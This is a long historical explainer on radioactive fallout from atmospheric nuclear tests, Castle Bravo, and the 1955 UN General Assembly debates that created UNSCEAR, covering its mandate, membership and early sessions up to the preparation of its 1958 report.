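# UNSCEAR and the International Scientific Assessment of Radioactive Fallout

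## What is fallout, and why was it an international dispute by 1955?

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR, or the Committee) is a body of scientists that reviews, for governments, how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. The UN General Assembly created it in December 1955, and its first full report appeared in August 1958. It first studied fallout, the radioactive material from a nuclear explosion that returns to the ground, near the test site or across the world. By 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and France and China did so later. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the Committee counted 543 such tests up to 1980, with a combined force of 440 megatons, equivalent to 440 million tons of TNT.

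### How an explosion makes fallout

A nuclear weapon releases energy by fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. A hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb adds fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Each atom that splits leaves two lighter fragments, both usually radioactive. Neutrons from the explosion also make nearby material radioactive, and some of the uranium or plutonium remains unsplit. The fireball vaporises all of this and carries it upward. As the vapour cools, it condenses into particles.

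If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, water or coral, and the vapour condenses on heavy grains, called local fallout, that drop within hours, while they are still intensely radioactive. If the bomb explodes high enough, no heavy grains form and nearly all the radioactive material drifts away as fine dust. The Committee set the dividing height at 55 × Y^0.4 metres, where Y is the force of the explosion in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). That comes to about 180 metres for a 20-kiloton bomb and about 2,600 metres for a 15-megaton one. For a test on the surface, the Committee assumed that half of the strontium and caesium came down locally or within a few thousand kilometres.

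How far the rest travels depends on how high the explosion lifts it. Smaller explosions leave most of their debris in the troposphere, the layer of air where weather occurs, which extends up to about 9 kilometres near the poles and 17 near the equator. Rain washes this tropospheric fallout down within weeks, mostly at latitudes close to that of the test. Explosions in the megaton range push debris higher, into the stratosphere, where rain can't reach it and winds spread it around the globe for months or years. It sinks back into the troposphere mainly over the middle latitudes, fastest in spring. Stratospheric fallout therefore lands most heavily on the temperate zones, wherever the bomb went off. Between 1953 and 1965 the northern hemisphere, home to 89 percent of the world's people by the Committee's figures, received about five times as much strontium as the southern.

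The long delay also affects which isotopes reach the ground. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, has a half-life of eight days, meaning that half of any quantity decays in that time. Practically none of it survives a year in the stratosphere, which is some 45 half-lives. Strontium-90, with a half-life of nearly 29 years, loses only about 2 percent in a year. The Committee calculated that about 90 percent of the strontium-90 that reached the ground came through the stratosphere, compared with less than 5 percent of the iodine-131. Tests of more than one megaton supplied over 90 percent of all the fission energy. Worldwide strontium fallout therefore came largely from the hydrogen bomb, whose prototype the United States tested in November 1952. Until 1958, American tests contributed most of what fell on the northern hemisphere.

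### Strontium-90 and the food chain

Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, and living things process it in much the same way. *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1955), a public report by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), described how strontium-90 reaches people. Rain carries it onto leaves and into the soil, where roots take up part of it. People eat the plants, or consume meat and milk from animals that grazed on them, and the strontium settles in their bones. It continues to irradiate the bone and the marrow, where blood cells form, so people feared bone cancer and leukaemia. Milk was the obvious worry in Europe and North America, and rice was in Japan. Higuchi's history of the dispute, *Political Fallout*, covers the later discovery of highly contaminated Japanese rice.

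Two other substances matter over the long run. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, behaves like potassium and spreads through the soft tissues. It also irradiates people from the ground. Carbon-14 forms when neutrons from an explosion strike nitrogen in the air. It enters every living thing and lasts for thousands of years, so it gives a very small dose to each person over hundreds of generations.

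### Dose, and the question of a safe one

Dose is the amount of radiation energy that a body or an organ absorbs. Scientists in the 1950s expressed it in rads or, more loosely, in roentgens. For the radiation discussed here, one roentgen gives the body roughly one rad. The modern unit, the gray, equals 100 rads. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land (American Scientist, 2006) put the external dose from natural sources at about 0.1 rad a year and the dose from a whole-body CT scan at 1.5 to 2 rads.

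Somatic effects are harm to the exposed person. Some, such as burns and radiation sickness, appear within hours or weeks and occur only above a threshold dose, according to the UK government's *UK atmospheric nuclear weapons tests* factsheet on health. Leukaemia and other cancers appear years later and occur by chance, so a doctor can seldom tell whether radiation caused a particular case. Genetic effects are harm passed to descendants through mutations. The geneticist Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays could cause mutations. Genetic harm was the earliest worry about fallout, and in 1954 nobody could know what later studies would show. Decades of follow-up on bomb survivors and medical patients have not found it in human children, as Simon and his co-authors point out, and cancer is now the main concern.

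Geneticists and physicians disagreed about whether cancer and mutation also have a threshold. Jolly (2004), in *Thresholds of uncertainty*, traced the split to their different training. Geneticists had worked with radiation before the war and had concluded that damage was proportional to dose, however small the dose. Physicians generally expected a threshold for injury to the body. So most geneticists thought they had a duty to warn the public, while physicians thought it irresponsible to frighten people about improbable harm.

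Official standards were also changing. In 1936 the US National Bureau of Standards published a "tolerance dose" for workers of 0.1 roentgen a day, on the theory that the body could take that much without harm. Ten years later the American standard-setting committee began using the term "permissible dose" instead, acknowledging that no level could be certified as safe. According to *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025), the research behind the change confirmed that harm rose in proportion to dose at high and intermediate levels, but nobody had confirmed this at low levels.

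The linear no-threshold assumption extends that straight line all the way down. It holds that harm is proportional to dose even for the smallest dose, so that

expected cases = number of people × dose per person × risk per unit of dose.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 100 rads gives one person in a hundred a fatal leukaemia, and that fallout gives everyone on Earth 0.1 rad. If risk is proportional to dose, each person's risk from fallout is one in 100,000, which is very small. In a town of 10,000 people, the most likely number of deaths is zero, but among the mid-1950s world population of about 2.7 billion, the same risk means 27,000 deaths. If instead there is a threshold at 1 rad, below which radiation causes no leukaemia, the number is zero. Health statistics could not show which answer is right, because about one person in a hundred dies of leukaemia anyway, and 27,000 extra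 deaths would be undetectable among 27 million.

Some specialists distrust this kind of multiplication when the doses are very small. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) quotes a Committee estimate of 30 million person-sieverts for all atmospheric tests, which is the sum of everyone's doses (for most fallout radiation, a sievert equals a gray). The agency suggests it might be better to stop adding once the dose rate becomes insignificant, since carbon-14 and similar substances give each person so little. Deciding which dose rates are insignificant raises the threshold question again.

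### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a UN trust territory under American administration. The test, called Bravo, was the first in the Castle series. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, gives the expected yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers had underestimated how much energy the lithium fuel would release. Because the bomb stood on coral, the fireball lifted an enormous mass of it, and much of that fell on inhabited atolls to the east.

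About three and a half hours after the explosion, a gritty ash began to settle on 18 people from Rongelap who were fishing and gathering copra on Ailinginae, some 135 kilometres from Bikini. Two hours later it reached the 64 people on Rongelap itself, then 28 American weathermen on Rongerik, and the next day it reached Utrik. The American military evacuated the islanders only after two days. No other nuclear test gave people doses as high. Simon, Bouville and Land put the external dose on Rongelap at about 2 gray (200 rads). Twice that dose kills nearly half of those who receive it. Radioactive iodine on food and cooking utensils did further damage, and in American Scientist the same three scientists estimate that a one-year-old's thyroid received more than 100 gray.

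A Japanese tuna boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*, was also downwind. Its 23 crewmen spent 14 days sailing home with the ash aboard and received between 1.7 and 6 gray, about half of it in the first day. The world learned what had happened when they reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March; the United States had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. Japanese officials then checked tuna landings against the strictest available standard, hoping to reassure shoppers. Higuchi recounts that the checks found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic, which gave rise to an anti-nuclear movement led by housewives. American specialists offered to help treat the crew but, for security reasons, would not tell the Japanese doctors what was in the ash. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated. In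 January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation.

### The AEC's reassurance

The AEC, which both developed nuclear weapons and judged their safety, had to explain all this. On 31 March 1954 the American president introduced Strauss to reporters, remarking that there had been "some slight interest" in the Pacific tests (Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*). Strauss (1954), in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, then reassured them on nearly every point. He said he had visited the evacuated islanders and found them "well and happy", apart from two old people with unrelated illnesses, and that the medical staff expected no sickness among them. He said the fishermen's skin lesions probably came from the chemistry of the scorched coral rather than from radioactivity, and that their boat "must have been well within the danger area". He also said American inspectors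 had found no radioactive fish in shipments from the Pacific.

Documents in the National Security Archive collection cast doubt on several of these assurances. The boat was 14 miles outside the danger area, which had been set up to keep out spies rather than to protect health. In May the AEC's own medical division concluded from urine samples that the crew had taken radioactive material into their bodies, and thought it unwise to assume that all would recover. In July a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna imported from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo.

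In the best-known phrase of his statement, Strauss told reporters that radiation was "far below the levels which could be harmful" to people, animals or crops. He was referring to the small rise in background radiation inside the United States, although Lindee and colleagues quote the phrase as a verdict on Bravo's fallout as a whole. Many physicians would have accepted the claim as it applied to Americans that spring. But it did not answer the geneticists' objections, and it did not apply to people in Rongelap or Yaizu.

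### Nehru's standstill

Two days later Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, addressed the lower house of the Indian parliament. His speech, recorded in the House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954), was mostly about the bomb as a weapon, its threat to civilisation and the need for disarmament. But Nehru also treated the tests themselves as a danger. He argued that even scientists did not seem to know the full effects of these explosions, that the open ocean was no longer open to those who fished in it, and that "Asia and her peoples" always seemed to be nearest to the tests.

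Nehru wanted the powers to agree at once to halt the explosions, a step he called a standstill, without waiting for a much harder agreement on production and stockpiles. He also asked the weapon states and the United Nations to publish the known effects of the bombs and an adequate indication of effects that were "unknown but probable". He thought informed world opinion would do more than anything else to bring about a halt. On 8 April India sent the statement to the UN Disarmament Commission (1954). The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations on 20 April, asking for an end to the tests or, failing that, for proper precautions and compensation.

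The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium before the end of the month. They argued that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviet Union could catch up during a moratorium and then break it. Britain was also reluctant. When a member of the House of Commons asked in March 1955 whether the government would support the Indian plan, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden answered that the question did not yet arise and noted that the plan covered only hydrogen bombs.

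### A count of victims or a fraction of nature

By then the argument was between two ways of describing the same hazard, and the AEC's was to compare it with familiar ones. In the February 1955 report, Strauss and the agency were frank about what fallout would do in a war. Bravo had so contaminated some 7,000 square miles that survival there might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. They were calm about the tests, saying that all explosions to date, including Soviet and British ones, had given the average American about a tenth of a roentgen. That was the same as one chest X-ray, and by their account a hundredth of the natural radiation a person receives over the reproductive years. The fraction seems too low, since thirty years of natural external radiation at 0.1 rad a year come to about 3 rads, which would make fallout nearer a thirtieth. They also said that strontium in the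 soil would have to increase many thousand times before anyone noticed an effect. The report conceded "a certain element of risk", compared it to the risk of hauling gasoline on the highways, and said it should be weighed against the nation's security.

Critics of nuclear testing described its harm in numbers of people. On 22 February 1955, a member of the House of Commons told the prime minister, Winston Churchill, that the American geneticist Alfred Sturtevant had estimated that 1,800 babies had already been born with some defect because of radioactivity. The member asked for a suspension of tests, but Churchill refused.

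The two descriptions can both be true. In the worked example above, fallout kills 27,000 people and raises the number of leukaemia deaths by a tenth of one percent. The estimates that Simon, Bouville and Land published half a century later use real figures and can be described in the same two ways.

| Harm over a lifetime (American Scientist) | Added by fallout | Expected anyway | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
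| Leukaemia deaths, United States | 1,800 | 1.5 million | 0.12% |
| Cancers from external radiation, United States | 22,000 | 60 million | 0.04% |
| Thyroid cancers from Nevada tests, United States | 49,000 | 400,000 | 12% |
| Thyroid cancers, Marshall Islands | 219 | 126 | 174% |

The fraction of disease cases caused by fallout is tiny when the exposed population is large and the disease is common. In the Marshall Islands, the percentage is alarming even though the number of cases looks small.

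The comparison with natural radiation also depends on an unstated assumption about whether small doses are harmful. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and natural radiation lies below it, then a little more has no effect. If harm is proportional to dose, natural radiation itself kills people, and a hundredth of that dose kills a hundredth as many, which is still a great many people worldwide. The comparison with a chest X-ray is also imperfect, because the patient benefits from the X-ray. The critics' figures looked exact, but they depended on a risk per rad that nobody had measured at such doses. Even the 2006 estimate of 49,000 thyroid cancers has an uncertainty range of 11,300 to 212,000.

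To assess the hazard of fallout better, a scientist in early 1955 needed measurements of strontium in soil, milk and bones from many countries. The AEC held most of the existing measurements. It had begun its worldwide monitoring in secret, partly to gather military intelligence.

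## Who created the Committee, and what was it allowed to say?

In April 1954 Nehru asked the weapon states and the United Nations to publish what they knew about the bombs' effects. On 6 March 1955 the Federation of American Scientists, a membership organisation, released a plan, addressed to the US government, for a UN commission to examine those effects. *FAS Proposes Study* (1955) describes the plan. The commission would study the contamination from bomb tests and find out how intense the radiation was. It would weigh scientific opinion on the biological and genetic effects and set an agreed danger threshold. It would then report to the General Assembly and recommend ways to keep the tests below that threshold.

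The plan would not have banned testing, but it would have given the United Nations a say in how much testing was too much. Most geneticists believed that no dose was harmless, so the commission would have had to set a limit by deciding how much genetic damage to accept.

American newspapers liked the idea, partly because it stopped short of a ban. The Washington Post, which had earlier called for a moratorium on tests, offered to modify its proposal in the hope that the federation's would win wider approval. The Washington Star thought the United States should itself take the plan to the UN, to win favour in countries where people had misunderstood its tests or heard them misrepresented. Fallout was also controversial at home. That same month, two medical scientists at the University of Colorado warned that people concerned with public safety could no longer ignore fallout from the Nevada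 tests, and the state's governor called for the scientists' arrest.

Higuchi credits the scientists' movement with breaking a stalemate among geneticists, who had no institution of their own in which to settle their differences. The US government then made a narrower proposal through its representative at the United Nations, who had suggested by early July that the organisation collect information on how radiation affects human beings. In a written answer of 6 July, the British government welcomed the initiative and offered the UN a report that Britain's Medical Research Council was preparing (Hansard, 1955). Sweden was also among the first governments to suggest an international study.

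### The argument over bombs

India asked for a debate too, so the Assembly took up the subject that autumn under a two-part agenda item. The American part concerned the co-ordination of information about radiation and health, and the Indian part also mentioned "experimental explosions of thermo-nuclear bombs". Two years later, a delegate recalled in the General Assembly that the United States and India had raised the question together, with Soviet support. They agreed that there should be a committee but disagreed about most of its details.

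The debate took place among government delegates in the First Committee, which handled the Assembly's political and disarmament questions. Eight countries, including the United States and Australia, had submitted a draft resolution. In its memorandum asking for the debate, the American government had already concluded that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health". V. K. Krishna Menon, the Indian delegate, quoted this statement back on 4 November (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 780th Meeting*, 1955). Poland's delegate had said two days earlier that the Americans were trying to reassure public opinion.

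Australia's delegate, Percy Spender, gave the fullest statement of the sponsors' case. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955), he said that over thirty years a person at sea level received about 1.5 roentgens from cosmic rays, up to 3 from soil and rocks, and 1 from potassium in the body. Medical X-rays added about half a roentgen in a country with good health services, and reactors and bombs had so far added only a little. Spender saw no apparent cause for alarm, but he thought it hard to justify accepting that conclusion without discussion, since doctors and geneticists disagreed and a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects. He wanted measurements to start at once, if only to give later generations a baseline.

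Menon was not persuaded by the argument that people already live in a sea of radiation. He argued that the human body had adapted to the normal level, and that a rise might be as disastrous as a significant change in temperature. Spender's figures weaken this argument. Someone who moved from the coast to a town a few thousand feet up would receive an extra 1.5 roentgens over thirty years, fifteen times what the AEC said all the tests to date had given the average American. Menon had a stronger argument when he said that mutations had no threshold, because any added radiation would then do some harm, whether or not the body had adapted to the existing level.

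Pierson Dixon, the British delegate, wanted to keep the military uses of atomic energy out of the discussion altogether. He also refused to separate fallout from other radiation, saying that mutations from the peaceful uses of atomic energy mattered just as much and that the committee should study them all together. This was scientifically sound, since a gene responds to the dose and not to its origin. It also suited Britain, which was testing bombs, because it made fallout one small item in a long list. Higuchi argues that Washington and London sponsored a purely technical committee to keep fallout apart from a test ban. The speeches fit that reading, although public speeches are better evidence of what a government wanted to exclude than of why.

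The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, wanted the opposite. He called test explosions the chief source of radioactivity and said that they and the peaceful atom were "as much unlike as a hurricane and a fan". He wanted the resolution to deal with the prohibition of nuclear weapons, and urged the Assembly to take a position on the public demand for an end to tests. He also proposed that the new committee study protection against radiation and the treatment of people exposed to it. Dixon objected that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office were already doing that. Kuznetsov replied that other bodies were also studying the effects of radiation, yet the sponsors were happy to assign that subject to the committee.

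In this debate, India's Menon concentrated on how the committee would work and did not propose an end to tests, though he felt bound to support an amendment from Indonesia and Syria that leaned towards ending them. He was uneasy about calling the committee "scientific", a word Britain had introduced during the debate, and said he assumed it would not be an academic body pursuing science for its own sake. Dixon answered that eminent scientists would join only if they were sure the work was essentially scientific. India also wanted the Secretary-General to have a larger role, including the power to publish what the committee collected.

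In the most consequential Indian amendment, Menon proposed that the committee collectively evaluate the reports it received. Dixon opposed this because of the "extraordinary difficulty" of getting even the geneticists of a single country to agree. He thought the committee should first gather the facts, and that it could decide for itself how useful each report was. His position gave people who hoped for an international verdict on fallout reason to worry.

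### Fifteen seats

The sponsors' draft provided for eleven members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Menon warned against creating an oligarchy in atomic energy. He said he did not wish to question the objectivity of Soviet or American scientists, but that countries with no commitments in the field might be the best qualified to examine the facts. He proposed adding Egypt and Mexico, and the Soviet Union proposed adding the People's Republic of China and Romania.

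On 4 November Ecuador's delegate, speaking for the Latin American countries, proposed adding Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico to the committee. He pointed out that the draft gave four seats to "Anglo-Saxon" countries and one to the whole of Latin America. He said that Belgium had a distinguished record in atomic science and that Egypt would represent another important group of UN members. Brazil backed the amendment, although the draft already gave it a seat as a member of the advisory committee for that summer's Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy.

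The United States and Britain resisted enlarging the committee. James Wadsworth, the American delegate, said that a larger one would be unwieldy and that scientific effectiveness had to come first. Dixon thought eleven members was the best number and suggested that the committee's scientists could call on colleagues from neighbouring countries. But the amendment had twenty sponsors in an Assembly of sixty members, and India had already asked for two of the four states the sponsors wanted to add. The First Committee unanimously adopted the draft, including the four new members, on 7 November, the date given in the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955).

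The final list, which the rapporteur read to the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), had five members from the Americas (Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States), six from Europe (Belgium, Britain, Czechoslovakia, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union), three from Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India and Japan) and one from Africa (Egypt). Three of the fifteen had tested nuclear weapons, and two had communist governments. The enlargement tripled Latin America's seats and added an Arab state. The communist countries gained no seats, although their delegates had also asked for fairer geographical representation.

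Mainland China was the largest country missing from the Committee. A United Nations table of that session's resolutions shows that on 20 September the Assembly had voted 42 to 12, with 6 abstentions, on who should represent China. The vote shelved the question for the session and left the seat with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Kuznetsov argued that excluding the People's Republic would deprive the new committee of Chinese scientists' experience and of data from a vast area of the world. Dixon had already told the same meeting that a UN body had to respect UN decisions on representation.

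However, a country did not have to belong to the United Nations to join the Committee. Japan was not a member either, but the sponsors included it from the start, with a paragraph asking the Secretary-General to invite its government. Japanese scientists had studied Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, so a committee without them would have looked absurd. The people of Rongelap, who were among those most heavily exposed to fallout, had no seat and no government of their own to request one.

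### What the resolution asked for

The Assembly adopted resolution 913 (X), without a vote, on 3 December 1955. Some later accounts give the year as 1956, which is wrong: the Committee held its first sessions in the spring of that year. In the first of the resolution's seven operative paragraphs the Assembly established the Committee and asked each of the fifteen governments to designate one scientist, with alternates and consultants. In the second it gave the Committee six tasks:

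- (a) to receive and assemble two kinds of report from states: measurements of radiation and radioactivity in the environment, and scientific work on the effects of radiation on people and their surroundings;
- (b) to recommend uniform methods for collecting samples and counting the radioactivity in them;
- (c) to compile the measurements into an integrated whole;
- (d) to review the reports on effects, evaluating how useful each one was for the Committee's purposes;
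- (e) to report progress every year and, by 1 July 1958 or sooner, to produce a summary of radiation levels and effects, with its evaluations and suggestions for further research;
- (f) to send these documents to the Secretary-General, when it thought fit, for publication and distribution to states.

The other five paragraphs dealt with support and co-operation. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretary and other help, called on "all concerned" to make their studies and data available, and told the UN's specialized agencies to co-ordinate their work with the Committee's. It also issued the invitation to Japan and, at India's request, sent the Committee the record of the Assembly's debates on the subject, which included speeches about banning tests.

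Under task (a), the Committee could receive information only from states that belonged to the United Nations or one of its specialized agencies, and task (f) limited distribution in the same words. India fought this restriction to the end. On 3 December Menon tried once more to remove it, proposing that the Committee receive any information "furnished to it" and trust its eminent members to use it responsibly. He reminded delegates of the preamble's references to "man and his environment" and the "widest distribution" of scientific data, and argued that nobody could study radiation, the weather or disease germs within political limits. Wadsworth replied that the change would reopen political issues the Assembly had already decided. The restriction stayed, so mainland China could neither sit on the Committee nor formally send it measurements.

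Apart from suggesting research, the Committee could make recommendations to governments only under task (b). It could advise them on how to measure radioactivity in a sample, but the Assembly did not instruct it to tell them how much was acceptable. Its mandate left out the danger threshold in the federation's plan and the recommendations on keeping tests below it. The mandate also left out the work on protection and treatment that the Soviet Union wanted the Committee to do. The Committee could not inspect test sites or compel governments to release data.

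Task (d) preserved Dixon's distinction between judging the usefulness of a report and reaching a collective verdict on the hazard, but task (e) made that distinction hard to maintain. The Committee's summary had to bring together how much radiation people were receiving and what radiation did to them. Anyone who also knew the size of the population could then estimate the number of victims. No clause required or forbade the Committee to make this estimate, and none prevented members from saying that tests caused part of the exposure or that stopping them would reduce it. The Committee later had to vote on whether to say so in the report's conclusion.

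India had also won a smaller change to task (e). The sponsors agreed to delete "if appropriate" from their draft's call for yearly reports, so the Committee had to report to the Assembly every year. It also had to finish its summary within about two years and seven months. The Assembly did not ask any country to stop testing in the meantime. Kuznetsov supported the text despite its omissions.

### Governments' scientists and governments' data

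The Assembly appointed the Committee's member countries, which then chose the scientists who would represent them. Wadsworth told the plenary meeting that the Committee would be "a governmental body" even though its members would be scientists, because governments would designate them and neither the Assembly nor the Secretary-General would take part in the choice.

The Assembly's budget committee had agreed, against the advice of its own experts, that the United Nations should pay the fifteen members' travel and living expenses, which it estimated at $43,000. Wadsworth feared that the payments would suggest that the scientists were serving in a personal capacity or as advisers to the Secretary-General. Dixon agreed that governments should pay for their own representatives, and both men asked the budget committee to reconsider. A month earlier Dixon had insisted on the word "scientific" and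 described a team of experts who would command the respect of colleagues throughout the world. The two sponsors had emphasised science when other delegates brought up weapons, but in the dispute over expenses they emphasised that the scientists represented governments.

Appointing countries rather than individuals had practical advantages. Brazil's delegate argued that it would give the Committee access to all the resources of each country, whereas a single person, however outstanding, could contribute only so much. Menon had objected to the phrase "one scientist" partly because no one person could cover physics, genetics, medicine and meteorology. He also thought the scientist would end up choosing the rest of the delegation, which was properly the government's job. The final text allowed alternates and consultants, which met most of his objection but also favoured states with large research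 establishments, since they could send a specialist for every topic.

Governments could also influence the findings through the kind of scientist they sent, because geneticists and physicians disagreed about thresholds. Wadsworth promised that the American representative would be an eminent figure in radiology, assisted by experts in the other relevant specialities. A government could choose in good faith and still tilt the Committee towards one answer on small doses.

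The Committee had no laboratory or monitoring stations, and the states that tested weapons had the best measurements of what the tests released. Many other countries had few measurements of their own to compare with them. Spender acknowledged that some states could not obtain the special measuring equipment, and suggested regional programmes that would extend to the Pacific islands and the poles. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld pointed to the World Meteorological Organization, which already ran an international network for collecting weather observations and could help monitor radiation continuously.

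Carlos Romulo of the Philippines suggested that the United Nations run its own monitoring service, with posts wherever there were gaps in the global data. He asked countries to offer land for the posts, even if it meant giving up a little sovereignty. In the interests of harmony, he did not press the idea as a formal amendment, but he hoped that the scientists might recommend it if they found the national reports inadequate. He also asked the testing powers to consider inviting the Committee to watch an explosion, provided that all of them did so. The Assembly included neither suggestion in the resolution, and the Committee started work with the measurements governments chose to send.

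## How did scientists from fifteen states agree on one report?

Scientists in two member countries published their own assessments before the Committee had examined any evidence. In June 1956, three months after the Committee's first session, the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council each issued a long report on radiation and health. Their governments sent the Committee both reports, which were the first submissions it received.

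### Two national reports

The Academy is a private body that advises the American government. After Bravo, several scientific societies asked for a study of the possible effects of continued testing, and the Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, used money from the Rockefeller Foundation to bring together about 100 scientists. The British inquiry was official. According to an American *Critique of British Medical Research Council The Hazards to Man*, the prime minister told the council on 29 March 1955 to appoint a committee under Harold Himsworth to review the medical evidence.

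The two groups agreed that no dose of radiation was genetically harmless and that X-rays were giving people a much larger dose than bomb tests. The Atomic Energy Commission's comparison of the two reports (1956), which Strauss sent to President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser that July, summarises the Academy's figures. The Academy's geneticists were unanimous that any dose to the reproductive cells causes mutations in proportion to its size. They estimated that by the age of 30 the average American receives 4.3 roentgens from natural sources and 3 from medical X-rays, and would receive about 0.1 from fallout if tests continued at the rate of the past five years. They thought it would probably take between 30 and 80 roentgens to double the natural mutation rate, so the dose from fallout would raise it by between an eighth and a third of one percent. The British scientists put the dose to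 the reproductive organs from fallout at about 1 percent of the natural dose, and the dose from diagnostic X-rays at 22 percent.

The Academy's pathologists and the British committee disagreed about strontium-90. The highest amounts that either group reported in the general public were about a thousandth of what official standards allowed in the bones of an adult who worked with radiation. The Academy's pathologists saw no reason to hesitate over letting everyone carry a tenth of that limit, about a hundred times the highest reported amounts. The British committee thought the matter would need immediate consideration if the amount showed signs of rising much beyond a hundredth of the limit, or about ten times the highest reported amounts.

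The two limits are not quite comparable, since the British one was a point at which to reconsider and the American one was a tolerable level. The difference still mattered, because strontium already in the stratosphere would keep falling for years after any decision to stop testing. The Academy's meteorologists thought it stayed up for ten years on average, and the AEC thought five.

Strauss told the disarmament adviser that there was "some difference" in the strontium data and that the Academy's report was reassuring about tests. He expected the reports to have little effect on the AEC's position on testing. Higuchi describes a strong disagreement over the cancer risk, which led arms control supporters in both countries to demand a suspension of tests as a precaution. A tenfold gap supports Higuchi's description better than Strauss's.

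Shields Warren chaired the Academy committee that set the more generous limit. He was a pathologist who had directed the AEC's division of biology and medicine from 1948 to 1952, and he was now the American representative on the UN Committee.

### Closed meetings

The Committee first met in New York from 14 to 23 March 1956, behind closed doors. On the opening day an American official predicted "the usual political maneuvering from unfriendly sources" over mainland China and the dangers of testing, in a note for the Operations Coordinating Board, which co-ordinated national security policy (*Briefing Note re Status Report Item 24.b*, 1956). The American mission to the UN planned to attract as little attention as possible and to issue no statements.

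The scientists spent most of the session on organisation. The United Nations' *Premier rapport annuel du Comité scientifique* (1956), the Committee's first progress report, records that they elected C. E. Eddy of Australia as chairman and Carlos Chagas of Brazil as vice-chairman. They divided their subject into five parts: genetics, the effects of radiation from inside and outside the body, natural radioactivity, medical and occupational exposure, and contamination of the environment, which included fallout. On 9 April the Committee's secretary sent governments the session's conclusions, and the Committee invited them to submit measurements.

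In May, Warren described the session to the advisers on biology and medicine at the Atomic Energy Commission (1956). He thought its most important result was an arrangement for exchanging information, and said the members had "finally" agreed that every country should receive everything the Committee received. When an AEC official asked Warren what he would like to submit, he answered that any fallout data would help "as it comes from the shots". The United States was testing in the Pacific that month.

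The advisers' chairman, the physicist Gioacchino Failla, worried that the UN Committee would undermine the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent group of specialists that recommended dose limits, and that it "might become a political agency". Warren and Failla agreed that the two bodies had entirely separate jobs. The Committee kept to that division and consistently refused to set a maximum permissible dose, although the Federation of American Scientists had wanted a UN commission to set one.

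Ray Appleyard, the Committee's secretary, later explained the process in an article for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Committee held five sessions before it finished its report. Between sessions, from mid-1956, a small group of scientists stayed at UN headquarters to read the submissions and check them against the published literature. Many belonged to national delegations and gave up a year of their own research.

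The Committee kept official records of only a few plenary meetings, where members elected officers, fixed dates and adopted papers they had already approved. They did the scientific work in private groups that kept no official record. The members of a group could change from day to day, depending on the problem. According to Appleyard, no delegation pressed for a place in any of these groups. He thought such a group needed a hard problem, a good chairman, a blackboard and plenty of chalk. He said biologists and physicists disagreed more often than scientists from different countries did.

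That may well be true, but no minutes exist to check it against, and Appleyard was describing his own committee. He also mentions that diplomats from the national missions were always available to advise the scientists on keeping the discussion scientific. A delegate could use this advice to stay out of politics, or to learn what his government wanted him to avoid.

The members also agreed early on to print any minority view in full. A member who lost an argument could then register dissent without rejecting the whole report, and no one would have to accept a weak compromise for the sake of unanimity.

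### From X-rays to one big report

The second session ran from 22 October to 2 November 1956, according to the caption of a UN photograph, *Second Session of Atomic Radiation Scientific Committee* (1956). The photograph shows British, Soviet and Swedish delegates at the table together. Eddy had died, and Chagas replaced him as chairman. The Committee prepared letters to medical journals on doctors' responsibility in using X-rays. This subject was easy to agree on because it did not involve any government's weapons and both national reports had found that doctors could reduce the dose.

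Even so, strontium-90 headed the Committee's list of topics needing special study. The members wanted it measured from the stratosphere through rain, soil and grass to food and bones, especially children's bones. They also wanted figures for calcium and non-radioactive strontium in soils and foods, because both affect how much strontium-90 a plant or a person takes up.

The yearly progress reports contained no scientific findings. Appleyard wrote in the IAEA article that this was because the physics and the biology depended on each other. The biologists had to decide which tissues mattered for leukaemia or mutation before the physicists could calculate the dose to those tissues, and the biologists then needed that dose to estimate the harm. A partial report would have given doses without indicating their importance.

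Czechoslovakia lost patience with this. Its delegate complained on 7 November 1957, in the United Nations' *First Committee 894th Meeting* (1957), that the Committee had not been able to produce the yearly summaries of radiation levels and effects that the Assembly had asked for. He proposed a conference, open to scientists from all over the world, for early 1959. A week later the Assembly asked the Committee to finish as early as it could and to make the report available to the second Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in September 1958. (UN General Assembly records show that it met the original deadline with two and a half weeks to spare.)

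### Who had the measurements

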